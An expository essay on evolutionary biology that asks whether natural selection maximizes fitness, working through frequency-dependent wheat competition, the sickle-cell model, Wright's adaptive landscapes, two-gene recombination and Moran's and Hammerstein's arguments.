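# Frequency-dependent selection and evolution that maximizes nothing

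## Selection, fitness and what it would mean for evolution to maximize something

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when some heritable types leave more offspring than others. Biologists call a type's expected reproductive success its fitness, and they often describe selection as maximizing fitness. This description fits some cases well but can fail when selection is frequency-dependent, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common the various types are. Such selection can lower the reproductive success of a whole population, generation after generation, even if the climate stays the same and no new predator arrives.

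Fitness depends on the environment, and biologists measure it in more than one way. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define absolute fitness as the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect over one life cycle. Another common measure is the rate at which a type's numbers grow. If members of one type give birth at a rate of 0.2 a year and die at a rate of 0.1, each leaves 2 offspring in an average lifetime, and the type grows at a rate of 0.1 a year. If both rates double, the lifetime total is still 2, but the growth rate is 0.2, so this faster type takes over when a population is recovering from a disaster. The claim that selection maximizes fitness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure. For an annual crop, where every plant lives one season, the two measures carry the same information, so one can just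 count seeds.

### Tall and short wheat

A tall wheat plant takes light from its shorter neighbours, but it builds the extra stem from material that could have gone into grain. Agronomists documented decades ago that tall plants lower the grain production of the field, as *Shift in beneficial interactions during crop evolution* (2022) recounts. *Donald's Ideotype and Growth Redundancy* (2013) describes how this happens. Strong competitors get more than their share of light, water or nutrients and set more seed, so they spread. As they spread, they compete mostly with each other and lose their advantage, but they still use material to grow the extra stem and root. They end up with fewer seeds per plant than the weaker competitors they replaced.

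Let $x$ be the share of tall plants in the field, and suppose a tall plant sets $12 - 6x$ seeds and a short one sets $10 - 6x$. Tall neighbours shade both types equally, so a tall plant always sets two more seeds than a short plant in the same field. Average fitness, with each type weighted by its share, is $10 - 4x$.

| Share of tall plants | Seeds per tall plant | Seeds per short plant | Average fitness |
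|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0% | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| close to 100% | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The standard rule for how the shares change is the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $f_i$ is the type's fitness and $\bar{f}$ is average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. With only two types the equation reduces to $\dot{x}_1 = x_1 x_2 (f_1 - f_2)$, so the direction of change depends only on which type is fitter, and change is slow while either type is rare. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, describe the equation as still the most widely used in evolutionary game theory, which treats encounters between types as games whose payoffs are offspring.

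Wheat reproduces once a season, so it is convenient to calculate the change season by season. A type's share next season is its share this season times its fitness, divided by average fitness. If half the field is tall, the tall share becomes $0.5 \times 9/8 = 0.5625$ the next season. (The gain of 0.0625 is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, $0.5 \times (9 - 8)$, divided by the average of 8.) Average fitness falls from 8 to $10 - 4 \times 0.5625 = 7.75$. A season later the field is 62.6% tall and the average is about 7.50. The tall share keeps rising until nearly every plant is tall and sets six seeds, in a field where short plants alone would have set ten each.

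The average falls even though the fitter type spreads, because the additional tall plants shade the whole field. If the seed counts had stayed at 9 and 7, the shift towards tall plants would have raised the average to 8.125, but the extra shade reduces every plant's seed count by 0.375. Since tall and short plants lose the same amount, the loss doesn't affect which type spreads, and selection acts only on the two-seed difference between them.

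When fitnesses are constant, there is no shade term. *Density games* (2013) accordingly treats constant selection as a special case of frequency-dependent selection, and describes the general case as a fitness landscape that changes as the population moves over it.

Frequency-dependent selection can also favor whichever type is rare, and it then tends to maintain a mixture rather than fixing one type. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, give the example of adders, which come in a patterned and a black form. Crows probably prey more heavily on whichever form is common, so each form does better when it is rare.

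The replicator equation applies only to a large, well-mixed population whose types would all grow at the same rate without interactions. Tarnita and Traulsen show that if one type grows faster on its own, calculating the types' shares requires tracking total numbers too, and a type that loses the game may still survive. The equation also has no term for population size. Smith and colleagues raise this as a problem for relative-fitness models in general, because the modeller sets the population size from outside and it stays the same however low fitness falls. In such a model, a wheat field would remain full even if its plants averaged half a seed each.

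### Birch's four claims

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), separates four things people might mean when they say that selection maximizes fitness. The claim can be about the population's average fitness or each individual's strategy, and about where evolution comes to rest or the direction in which it moves.

| | Where evolution rests | Which way it moves |
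|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its average fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises average fitness |
| Individual strategy | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the fittest trait open to it | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

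MAX-A and MAX-B fit Sewall Wright's 1932 adaptive landscape, in which populations climb hills of average fitness. MAX-C and MAX-D are closer to economics, where a consumer does as well as possible within a budget.

The wheat field is a counterexample to MAX-A and MAX-B, because selection lowers the average at every step until it reaches the lowest value in the table. It doesn't contradict MAX-C or MAX-D. Whatever the mix of plants, a tall plant sets two more seeds than a short plant would in its place, and selection leads to a field in which every plant is tall. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Birch accepts this as a real form of maximization, provided one adds "given what the others are doing".

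Sickle-cell anaemia shows the opposite pattern. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, and two copies cause the disease. In the standard model, the variant settles at a low frequency that maximizes average fitness. But parents with one copy each also have children with two copies or none, so a good part of the population always lacks the best available trait. MAX-A therefore holds, but MAX-C fails. One of the two claims about direction can also hold while the other fails. If protection starts out very common, selection makes it less common while average fitness rises.

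The columns differ for a simpler reason, which is that knowing where a process can stop is not enough to work out how it moves. Every peak could be a resting point even if selection seldom carried populations to peaks, and selection could always move populations uphill yet stop partway up a slope. Birch points out that the difficult cases for MAX-D are those in which one gene after another spreads by outcompeting its immediate rivals, while the organisms get no closer to any optimum.

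The meaning of "stable" also matters. A defender of MAX-C can argue that the sickle-cell equilibrium is only temporary, since a mutation that gave the protection without the anaemia would spread. The biologist Peter Hammerstein made this into a general theory in 1996. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops, depending on genetic detail, before it reaches a final stop that no mutant can disturb, and he argued that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium. That supports MAX-C over the long run, if suitable mutations turn up and selection pressures stay the same for long enough. It does not support MAX-A, because an all-tall wheat field would also count as a final stop. Birch adds in *Fitness maximization* that the argument does not establish MAX-D either, because it describes the final stop without giving a reason to expect that the population will reach it.

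### Increases, by-products and goals

Selection increases average height in the wheat field because taller plants get more light and so leave more seed. The shade at soil level deepens just as steadily, but only as a side effect, since no plant ever spread by darkening the soil.

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that changes in only one direction along the path of a process. Finding one can reveal a lot about the path, for instance that the population never returns to a mix it has left, but it is not evidence of success. In the wheat field, average fitness falls under selection, so average fitness multiplied by minus one is a Lyapunov function that selection "maximizes". Saying that selection maximizes a quantity therefore means little without a statement of what the quantity measures.

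Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) discuss a less contrived case in *Disc Game Dynamics*. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the replicator equation can keep a population circling a mixed equilibrium at a constant distance, suitably measured. When the same process runs in discrete steps, the population drifts outward. The average payoff is zero throughout, so the drift cannot reflect improvement. They argue more generally that a population can keep adding more of whichever types are currently fit without optimizing any fixed objective, because the objective shifts as the population changes.

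Having a goal is different, because whoever has one will look for another route when the first is blocked. A wheat breeder who wants more grain per hectare, and who notices that the plants that outcompete their neighbours are lowering the yield, can discard those plants and select between whole plots instead. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* (2026) argues for this kind of breeding on the grounds that choosing the best individual plants means choosing the best competitors. Nothing in an unattended field corresponds to the breeder's change of plan. When biologists say that an animal "tries" to maximize its fitness, they mean that it behaves as if it had that aim, and Birch stresses that the analogy attributes no reasoning to the organism.

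### Ecologists against geneticists

Many behavioural ecologists take maximization for granted. Birch quotes a standard textbook by Davies, Krebs and West: "Individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness." He contrasts this with the view of the population geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who found hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for the way genes are inherited.

Griffin and West (2026), in *Studying adaptation at the invisible scale*, present the ecologists' argument that researchers can treat any organism, or any part of one, as a "maximizing agent" and then ask what benefits and drawbacks a trait has for it. For behaviour among relatives, the quantity maximized is inclusive fitness, which adds up a trait's effects on the reproduction of its bearer and the bearer's kin, with effects on kin weighted by relatedness. The approach yields testable predictions, and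 in their view it has transformed the study of large animals over the last fifty years. They allow exceptions, such as a tumour, which makes sense as an adaptation of a lineage of cells but not of the patient. Genes that promote their own transmission to the organism's detriment raise a related concern, but *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* defends treating the organism as a maximizing agent, arguing that the other genes usually prevent such genes from taking control of a trait.

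There is also a practical motive, since nobody knows the genetics underlying most behaviours in most species. Ecologists bet that they can do without this knowledge. Alan Grafen, a biologist sympathetic to maximization, named this bet the phenotypic gambit in 1984.

Population geneticists reply that average fitness is guaranteed to rise only in the narrow case where selection acts on one gene, mating is random, fitnesses are constant, and types differ only in survival. To some extent the two camps are arguing about different claims, since the geneticists' best-known counterexamples count against MAX-A and MAX-B, while the ecologists mostly rely on MAX-C. But MAX-C needs a separate argument, and the most ambitious attempt at one does not succeed.

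In his Formal Darwinism project, Grafen proves links between changes in gene frequency and optimal behaviour. The proofs leave out mutation, and extending them to frequency-dependent fitness was largely unfinished when Birch reviewed them. Birch's main objection is to the definition of equilibrium they use. If everyone in a population carries exactly one copy of the sickle-cell variant, everyone has the best trait and nobody is fitter than anybody else, so the population counts as being in equilibrium. But after one round of random mating, half the offspring carry two copies or none. Ecologists hope to find a more lasting state at the end of evolution.

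Smith and colleagues, who study which strategies tend to evolve, decline to claim that selection maximizes fitness, however fitness is defined. Birch would keep the idea of maximization but limit it to certain conditions. Some traits do come close to the best available, and if the conditions for that are rare, each such trait is evidence that those conditions held in that species' past. Biologists can then test for them, starting with how the animals mated, how their social life was organized and how readily mutation could rearrange the genes involved.

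## One gene with constant fitnesses: where average fitness rises

The standard model of sickle-cell anaemia meets all the conditions under which average fitness is sure to rise. Each person carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent, and each copy is either the ordinary variant, A, or the sickle-cell variant, S. Fitness here is the chance of surviving from birth to adulthood in a place with malaria, scaled so that people with one copy of each variant have a fitness of 1. Suppose people with two copies of A have a fitness of 0.9, because malaria kills some of them, and people with two copies of S have a fitness of 0.2, because of the anaemia.

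These figures are round but realistic. A. C. Allison estimated fitnesses in West Africa by comparing the number of people with each pair of variants to the number expected. *Adaptive Topographies* (Gardner, 2003) lists the results as 0.991 for AA, 1.104 for AS and 0.218 for SS. Dividing all three by 1.104 gives about 0.90, 1 and 0.20.

If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a newborn's two copies are like two independent draws from the parents' pool of copies. Let $q$ be the share of S in that pool.

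| Genotype | Fitness | Frequency among newborns | Frequency when $q = 1/9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | $(1-q)^2$ | 79.0% |
| AS | 1 | $2q(1-q)$ | 19.8% |
| SS | 0.2 | $q^2$ | 1.2% |

Weighting each fitness by its frequency gives the average:

$$\bar{w} = 0.9(1-q)^2 + 2q(1-q) + 0.2q^2 = 0.9 + 0.2q - 0.9q^2$$

Selection stops changing the shares of the two variants when their fitnesses are equal. A copy of S is paired with an A with probability $1-q$ and with another S with probability $q$, so its fitness is $(1-q) + 0.2q = 1 - 0.8q$. A copy of A has fitness $0.9(1-q) + q = 0.9 + 0.1q$. S has the higher fitness while it is rare, so it spreads until the two are equal at $q = 1/9$, or about 0.11. The slope of average fitness, $0.2 - 1.8q$, is zero at the same point, so selection stops where average fitness is highest. Average fitness is then about 0.911, compared with 0.9 in a population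 without S.

At this maximum, four out of five newborns don't have the best genotype. Nearly all of these are AA and remain exposed to malaria, while about one in eighty newborns has the anaemia. If a population consisted of only AS carriers, random mating would produce AA and SS offspring, and average fitness would drop from 1 to 0.775 in one generation. Selection would then raise it to 0.843 and 0.873 over the next two generations, and eventually toward 0.911.

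### Why the average cannot fall

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, derived a formula for the change in a variant's share over one generation:

$$\Delta q = \frac{q(1-q)}{2\bar{w}}\,\frac{d\bar{w}}{dq}$$

Everything in front of the slope is positive, so $q$ always moves in the direction in which average fitness increases. That is nearly a proof, but a population that changes in steps might jump over the peak and land lower on the other side. To rule this out, note that $\bar{w}$ is a quadratic in $q$, which makes it possible to write the change in average fitness exactly:

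$$\Delta\bar{w} = (\Delta q)^2\left[\frac{2\bar{w}}{q(1-q)} + w_{AA} - 2w_{AS} + w_{SS}\right]$$

The only negative term in the bracket is $-2w_{AS}$. AS carriers contribute $2q(1-q)w_{AS}$ to average fitness, so the first term is at least $4w_{AS}$, which more than cancels the negative term. The bracket therefore can't be negative, so average fitness rises or stays the same.

The result also holds for a gene with any number of variants. *Random evolutionary dynamics driven by fitness and house-of-cards mutations. Sampling formulae* (2017) calls this the mean fitness increase theorem. Seneta (1986), in *An Inequality from Genetics*, showed that for one class of fitness tables, the increase in average fitness has a minimum that depends on the variance in fitness.

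The proof needs quite a few assumptions:

- Only one gene affects fitness. With two, recombination can break up successful combinations.
- Mating is random, which is what makes the newborn frequencies $(1-q)^2$, $2q(1-q)$ and $q^2$.
- Each genotype's fitness is constant, whatever the value of $q$. Otherwise $\bar{w}$ would not be a quadratic with fixed coefficients.
- Genotypes differ only in survival, and by the same amount in both sexes. If the number of offspring depends on which genotypes mate with each other, the equations take a different form and usually behave differently, as Sigmund (1984) notes in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*.
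- Mutation and immigration are absent, and the population is large enough for chance to be negligible.

Wright complained that readers had misunderstood his formula, and stressed that "it applies only under the conditions implied in its derivation." When the genotypes' fitnesses depend on $q$, he corrected the slope of average fitness by subtracting the average rate at which those fitnesses change with $q$. Selection then need not raise average fitness. In his example of competition within a brood, a variant can spread without changing average fitness.

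### Wright's two landscapes

Ten years earlier, Wright had presented the same idea as a picture. E. M. East, who organized the 1932 congress of genetics, feared that biologists would not follow Wright's mathematics without one (Pigliucci 2008, *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*). Wright drew a contour map of peaks and valleys with unlabelled axes, and over the years he explained the map in two ways.

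On one reading, each point on the map is a genotype, its neighbours are the genotypes one gene replacement away, and its height is the fitness of an organism with that genotype. On the other, each point is a whole population, the axes are the frequencies of its gene variants, and the height is the population's average fitness.

The sickle-cell gene shows how different the two landscapes are. The genotype landscape consists of three separate points, with heights 0.9, 1 and 0.2. The population landscape is a smooth curve over $q$, with a peak of 0.911 at $q = 1/9$. A population occupies a single point on the curve, but its members are spread over all three genotypes. No point on the curve represents a population made up only of carriers, the fittest genotype, because random mating doesn't produce such a population at any value of $q$. The theorem applies to the curve, so it gives no reason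 to expect a population to gather at the fittest genotype.

William Provine, Wright's biographer, argued in 1986 that the two versions of the landscape cannot be combined, because a genotype's fitness cannot be plotted on a surface whose points are populations. He added that the genotype version has no graded axes from which to build a continuous surface. Wright replied that Provine had mistaken a metaphor for a mathematical model. Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, accept that Wright's own version is flawed but defend the picture as a fruitful source of ideas. Other critics doubt that a landscape with thousands of dimensions would have separate peaks. Provine seems to be right about the mathematics, and confusing the two versions matters here because it makes a theorem about a population's average fitness look as if it applied to individual organisms.

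Wright expected a great many peaks and thought that selection would take a species to the nearest one, which might be far from the highest. Allison's data include an example. West Africans also carry a third variant of the gene, C, and Gardner gives fitnesses of 1.446 for CC, 0.982 for AC and 0.788 for SC. In these unscaled figures, a population at the A–S peak has an average fitness of about 1.004, while one with only C would have 1.446. But when C is rare, almost every copy is paired with an A or an S. Its fitness is then about 0.96, so selection removes it. If A and S are in their resting proportions, C starts to spread only when it makes up more than about 8% of the gene copies, because CC people are then common enough to raise C's average fitness above that of the other variants. Wright proposed that chance fluctuations in small, partly isolated groups could carry them across such valleys.

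### Steepest ascent and the Shahshahani distance

With two variants, $q$ can only rise or fall, so only one direction of change raises average fitness. With three or more, many different combinations of changes would raise it. Motoo Kimura claimed in 1958 that selection takes the steepest of these, acting to "maximize the rate of increase in the average fitness," as *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) puts it. This claim, known as Kimura's maximum principle, concerns the direction of the next small step, so it doesn't imply that a population will reach the highest peak in average fitness.

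The principle looks false at first, as Sigmund (1984) points out in *The Maximum Principle for Replicator Equations*. The steepest path up a hill crosses the contour lines at right angles, and the paths selection takes generally do not. Suppose that each copy of three variants adds 3, 2 or 1 to its carrier's fitness, and that their shares are 1%, 49% and 50%. On an ordinary map, the steepest route would replace the third variant with the first and leave the second alone. Under selection, the second variant gains about 94% of the share the third loses, because there are so few copies of the first to multiply.

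Kimura's principle becomes a theorem if one measures distance in a way that the mathematician Shahshahani introduced in 1979. Take a small change in the population, in which the share $x_i$ of each variant changes by $dx_i$. Its squared length is

$$ds^2 = \sum_i \frac{(dx_i)^2}{x_i}$$

The squared length of a change is the sum, over all variants, of the squared change in each share divided by the share itself. Changes to rare variants therefore count as longer. With two variants, a small shift when one of them is at 1% is about five times as long as the same shift at 50%. In the example with three variants, raising the share of the rarest one requires a long change for a moderate gain in average fitness. Average fitness rises most per unit of length when the change mostly increases the second variant, as selection does.

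Shahshahani's distance has a justification independent of the principle. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) shows that it is the same as the Fisher information metric, which statisticians use to measure how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% is much easier to detect in a sample than a rise from 50% to 51%. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) describes this distance as making the map round, like part of a sphere.

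To see why the theorem holds, let $g_i$ be the slope of average fitness with respect to the share of variant $i$. Among all small changes of the same Shahshahani length, the one that raises average fitness most has

$$dx_i \propto x_i\,(g_i - \bar{g})$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of the slopes, weighted by the shares. This looks just like the replicator equation, except that it has slopes where the replicator equation has fitnesses. The two directions agree if each slope is the same positive multiple of the corresponding fitness. (The argument treats time as continuous, and the usual derivation of that version assumes that genotypes stay in their random-mating proportions throughout, which is not strictly true.)

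### Why the fitness table has to be symmetric

Write $a_{ij}$ for the fitness of variant $i$ when it is paired with variant $j$. The fitness of variant $i$ is $f_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$, and the slope of average fitness is

$$g_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j + \sum_j a_{ji}x_j$$

The first sum is how well variant $i$ does with its partners, and the second is how well its partners do with it. Selection responds only to the first. For a single gene, someone who inherits A from the mother and S from the father has the same fitness as someone who inherits them the other way round, so the table is symmetric, with $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$. The two sums are therefore equal, and each slope is twice the variant's fitness. The two copies share a body and survive or die together, so one cannot gain while the other loses.

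Frequency dependence alone doesn't lower average fitness. The fitness of a copy of S falls from nearly 1 to 0.2 as S becomes common, so selection between the variants is frequency-dependent even though each genotype's fitness is constant. Average fitness still rises because the table is symmetric.

The wheat field has no such symmetry. Its seed counts fit a table of this kind if each plant has one randomly chosen neighbour. A tall plant sets 12 seeds beside a short one and 6 beside another tall one, while a short plant sets 4 beside a tall one and 10 beside another short one. In the half-tall field, tall plants average 9 seeds and short ones 7, but the neighbours of tall plants average 5 and the neighbours of short plants 11. Adding each type's average to its neighbours' average gives slopes of 14 for tall and 18 for short. Average fitness therefore rises as short plants become more common,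 but selection makes tall plants more common because they set more seeds.

Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, give an asymmetric case in which average fitness can rise or fall. Three types of molecule form a ring, and each helps the next one replicate but gets no help back. With helping rates of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, any mixture that contains all three types settles at an average fitness of about 0.098. Another mixture would give 0.101, but a population that starts there moves away and ends up with lower average fitness. Symmetry guarantees that selection climbs the surface of average fitness, but some asymmetric tables allow it too, and Bratus and colleagues describe the exact conditions as an open question.

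## Two genes with recombination: how average fitness can fall

The one-gene theorem assumes that no second gene affects fitness. When a second gene does, average fitness can fall even if every genotype's fitness stays constant.

In this example, an organism carries one copy of each gene instead of two. One gene has variants A and a, and the other has B and b. Variant A works well with B, and a works well with b, so AB and ab individuals have a fitness of 1, which means they all survive to breed. Mismatched individuals, Ab and aB, have a fitness of 0.5. The population starts as half AB and half ab, so everyone has the highest possible fitness.

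They then mate at random. Half the matings are between two parents of the same type, whose offspring resemble them. The other half pair an AB parent with an ab parent. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, the offspring of these mixed pairs inherit each gene independently from one parent or the other, so half of them are mismatched. This reshuffling of genes is called recombination. A quarter of all newborns are therefore mismatched, and average fitness is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$.

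Half of the mismatched newborns die, so 85.7% of the survivors are matched. But when the survivors mate, recombination lowers the matched share among their offspring to 67.9%, and average fitness drops again, to about 0.839.

| Generation | Matched newborns | Linkage disequilibrium $D$ | Average fitness at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 67.9% | 0.089 | 0.839 |
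| 3 | 65.4% | 0.077 | 0.827 |
| eventually | 64.0% | 0.070 | 0.820 |

All four variants stay at 50% throughout. The only thing that changes is how often A occurs together with B. Geneticists measure this association by the linkage disequilibrium,

$$D = x_{AB}\,x_{ab} - x_{Ab}\,x_{aB}$$

where each $x$ is the share of one combination. If $D$ is zero, knowing that an individual has A gives no information about whether it has B. Free recombination halves $D$ every generation, while selection increases it by removing mismatched individuals. In the last row the two effects balance, because selection doubles $D$ before recombination halves it.

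The change in average fitness over one generation is

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}} - r\,D^{*}\,(w_{AB} + w_{ab} - w_{Ab} - w_{aB})$$

The first term is the gain from selection, which depends on how much fitness varies among the newborns. The second is the loss from recombination. Here $D^{*}$ is the linkage disequilibrium among the survivors, and $r$ is 0.5 for free recombination and 0 for genes that are always inherited together. Between generations 1 and 2, selection raises average fitness by 0.054 and recombination lowers it by 0.089.

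Because the first term is never negative, one could still say that selection raises average fitness and attribute the decline to recombination. But that defense no longer makes any claim about where the population is heading, which is what made the idea of climbing a landscape attractive. Birch traces the problem to inheritance. A gene that helped a parent can harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes, and selection among the parents does not reflect that harm.

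The decline in this example need not be permanent. An exactly even split is an unstable equilibrium, and a population that starts with 60% AB eventually becomes all AB. Its average fitness falls for three generations, to about 0.839, then climbs back toward 1.

### Moran's three results

The statistician P. A. P. Moran made the general case in a 1964 paper on the "nonexistence of adaptive topographies". He used the standard two-gene model, in which individuals carry two copies of each gene. Deakin (1973) lists three results from it in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*. The simpler one-copy example illustrates all three.

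Moran showed first that the frequencies of the gene variants don't determine average fitness. In the table, average fitness takes five different values while every variant stays at 50%. A population of only Ab and aB individuals would have the same variant frequencies and an average fitness of 0.5. Wright's population landscape has variant frequencies as its axes, so a single point on it would need many heights.

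Second, the states in which a population stops changing are not, in general, flat points of average fitness. The population in the example stops at 0.820, although more matching would raise its average fitness. As Birch emphasizes, this is not a peak at all, so the problem differs from being stuck on a low peak, which Wright had expected to happen often. Third, average fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

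Using the shares of the four combinations as the map's axes gives every point a single height. But the population still moves downhill and stops on slopes, so this change addresses only the first of Moran's results.

### When the increase returns

If the effects of the two genes add up, the bracket in the formula for $\Delta\bar{w}$ is zero. Suppose B adds 0.3 to fitness whether it is paired with A or a. Recombination then moves this advantage from one individual to another without changing the total, so it does not lower average fitness, and average fitness cannot fall. In 1969, Warren Ewens published the corresponding result for organisms with two copies of each gene. Geneticists call departures from additivity between genes epistasis, and the matched pairs in the example are an extreme case.

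Weak selection combined with frequent recombination (loose linkage) also nearly restores the increase in average fitness. Suppose mismatched individuals have a fitness of 0.99 instead of 0.5, and the population again starts with 60% AB and 40% ab. Average fitness falls by about half a percent over the first ten generations, as recombination breaks up the initial association between the two genes. It then rises for hundreds of generations while AB takes over. After the early phase, the loss from recombination roughly cancels the part of selection's gain that comes from favourable combinations. The remaining gain, from variants that are better on average, keeps average fitness rising except, possibly, very close to a resting point.

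*Selection-recombination-mutation dynamics* (Chakraborty and Chakraborty, 2023) adds weak mutation to this case. Each gene follows Wright's one-gene formula plus a term for mutation. If mutations at one gene don't depend on the state of the other, the population has a Lyapunov function and, barring borderline cases, settles at an equilibrium. The function combines average fitness with terms that are largest when each gene has the mix of variants that mutation alone would produce. Average fitness can therefore fall while this function rises, for instance when mutation keeps reintroducing a harmful variant that selection had made rare.

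### Populations that never settle

In a permanent cycle, a population keeps returning to the same mix of gene combinations, so anything calculated from the mix must also return to its earlier value and cannot always rise. If average fitness merely falls, some other quantity could still always rise.

Around 1980, Ethan Akin showed that two-gene models with constant genotype fitnesses can cycle in this way when time is continuous, and Alan Hastings found cycles in models with separate generations. The cycles come from selection and recombination acting together, and they require the two genes to remain in linkage disequilibrium. Thomas Nagylaki and colleagues later showed that, apart from borderline cases, the cycles cannot occur when selection is weak compared with recombination.

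Chakraborty and Chakraborty recover cycles under weak selection by making the mutations at the two genes depend on each other. In their example, chromosomes mutate in a ring, from AB to Ab to ab to aB and back to AB. They chose this pattern partly to keep the mathematics tractable, so the example shows that such cycles are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

Russell, Russell and colleagues (2019) study a mechanism with a clearer biological basis in *Stable cycling in quasi-linkage equilibrium*. One gene makes a protein that cuts DNA at a matching target, and the second gene is the target. A match benefits the organism. But the cell repairs the cut by copying the other chromosome, which may carry a target that the protein doesn't recognize, so unmatched targets spread. Once they are common, selection favours a new version of the protein that matches them, and the process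 starts again with the roles reversed.

In one of their simulated populations, this chase lasts for thousands of generations, with each variant swinging between near-extinction and near-fixation. Average fitness in their equations is about 1.1 when nearly everyone has a matching pair and about 0.9 when almost nobody does. With the same parameters but a more even starting mix, the oscillations die out.

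This model cycles even though linkage disequilibrium stays close to zero. The repair lets one chromosome replace part of the other in the same body, which breaks the symmetry behind the one-gene theorem. However, the cycle's stability depends on how time is modeled. Russell and colleagues find that the cycle attracts nearby populations when generations are separate and repels them when time is continuous. They also choose the parameters without the constraints that the biology would impose.

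### Should biologists keep the landscape?

Moran's results concern Wright's landscape of populations. The theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets has criticized the landscape of genotypes because it is usually drawn with only two horizontal dimensions, while real genotypes differ at thousands of genes.

With a thousand genes, each with two variants, every genotype has a thousand neighbours that differ from it at one gene. Suppose that one genotype in 500, chosen at random, is viable, and that all viable genotypes are equally fit. A viable genotype then has two viable neighbours on average, enough for long chains of viable genotypes to run through the whole space. A population could drift along such a chain without crossing a valley, so the problem Wright worried about most might seldom arise. Random viability is a crude assumption, since similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness. But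 the argument undermines the intuition that good genotypes must sit on isolated peaks.

In 2008, the philosopher Jonathan Kaplan concluded that biologists should give up the landscape picture and rely on formal models, even where those are hard to grasp intuitively. That same year, the philosopher Anya Plutynski tried to reconcile such criticism with the landscape's record as a heuristic, a tool for suggesting hypotheses and ways to test them.

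The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The map can help biologists find good questions, such as how a species gets from one successful combination of genes to another, even if it can't answer them. Moran's results show only that an answer based on the map's height may be wrong. Where selection is weak and recombination frequent, the map approximates the model well, and biologists can use it for more than finding questions.

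### Hammerstein's streetcar

Geneticists also used recombination to criticize evolutionary game theory, which predicts behaviour without modelling the genes behind it. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) describes how the mathematician Ilan Eshel compared game-theoretic predictions with genetic models while visiting Richard Lewontin's laboratory in 1975–76. The predictions "rarely" matched stable genetic equilibria, and Lewontin came to regard the approach as unreliable. John Maynard Smith, a co-founder of the approach, replied that if nobody could discuss a trait's evolution without knowing its genetics, most of physiology would be nonsense too.

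Eshel, Marcus Feldman and Peter Hammerstein later helped develop a better answer by separating two timescales. In the short term, selection and recombination rearrange a fixed set of gene variants until the population reaches an equilibrium. In the long term, new mutations arrive and may disturb that equilibrium. The short-term equilibria are the temporary stops in Hammerstein's streetcar analogy.

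In the sickle-cell example, the population rests at an average fitness of 0.911. A new variant that gave its carriers a fitness of 1, whatever it was paired with, would multiply by $1/0.911$, or about 1.10, each generation while rare, and would eventually replace both older variants. Similarly, in the two-gene example, a version of A that worked equally well with B and b would spread from the resting point, where average fitness is 0.820, growing by about 22% in its first generation.

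Selection can also act on the recombination rate. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) describes the reduction principle, which says that variants that lower the recombination rate can spread in a large, randomly mating population at equilibrium in a constant environment. They can spread because recombination breaks up combinations of alleles that selection has favored. The principle fails in a changing environment, where new combinations may be useful.

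Van Cleve also sets out the main theorem behind the streetcar argument. Suppose two genes determine how likely an individual is to choose one behaviour over another, and let $\hat{x}$ be the average probability in a settled population. A rare mutant multiplies at the rate

$$\lambda = \frac{w(x_\mu, \hat{x})}{w(\hat{x}, \hat{x})}$$

where $w(x, \hat{x})$ is the fitness of an individual with probability $x$ in that population, and $x_\mu$ is the average probability among the mutant's carriers. The mutant spreads if $\lambda$ is above 1. Recombination affects which other genes the carriers have, and so it affects $x_\mu$. But if no probability does better than $\hat{x}$, the carriers' average cannot do better either, whatever the recombination rate.

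Eshel and Feldman used this to prove that any equilibrium that resists all new mutants must produce an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), one that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. Conversely, an ESS that the existing variants can stably produce resists new mutants. Van Cleve thinks later work probably extends the result to any finite number of genes. An equilibrium that resists all new mutants is a fitness maximum when fitnesses are constant, but with frequency dependence it may be a state like the all-tall wheat field.

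The argument works only if the environment is steady, there is a supply of suitable mutations, and mutations are rare enough for the population to settle between them. The population must also be able to settle, but Eshel's account allows a new mutation to start a cycle or chaos. Grodwohl and Parker report that Eshel conceded that a real population may not have reached an ESS. They suspect that his scheme mostly reassured biologists who were already comfortable with the method.

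The kind of mutation also matters. *Frequency dependence 3.0* (2016) accepts that a mutant can end a sickle-cell-type stalemate if it overrides the other variants and produces the superior trait in every genetic background. But if genetic differences translate smoothly into differences in the trait, obstacles can remain during the final approach to an ESS.

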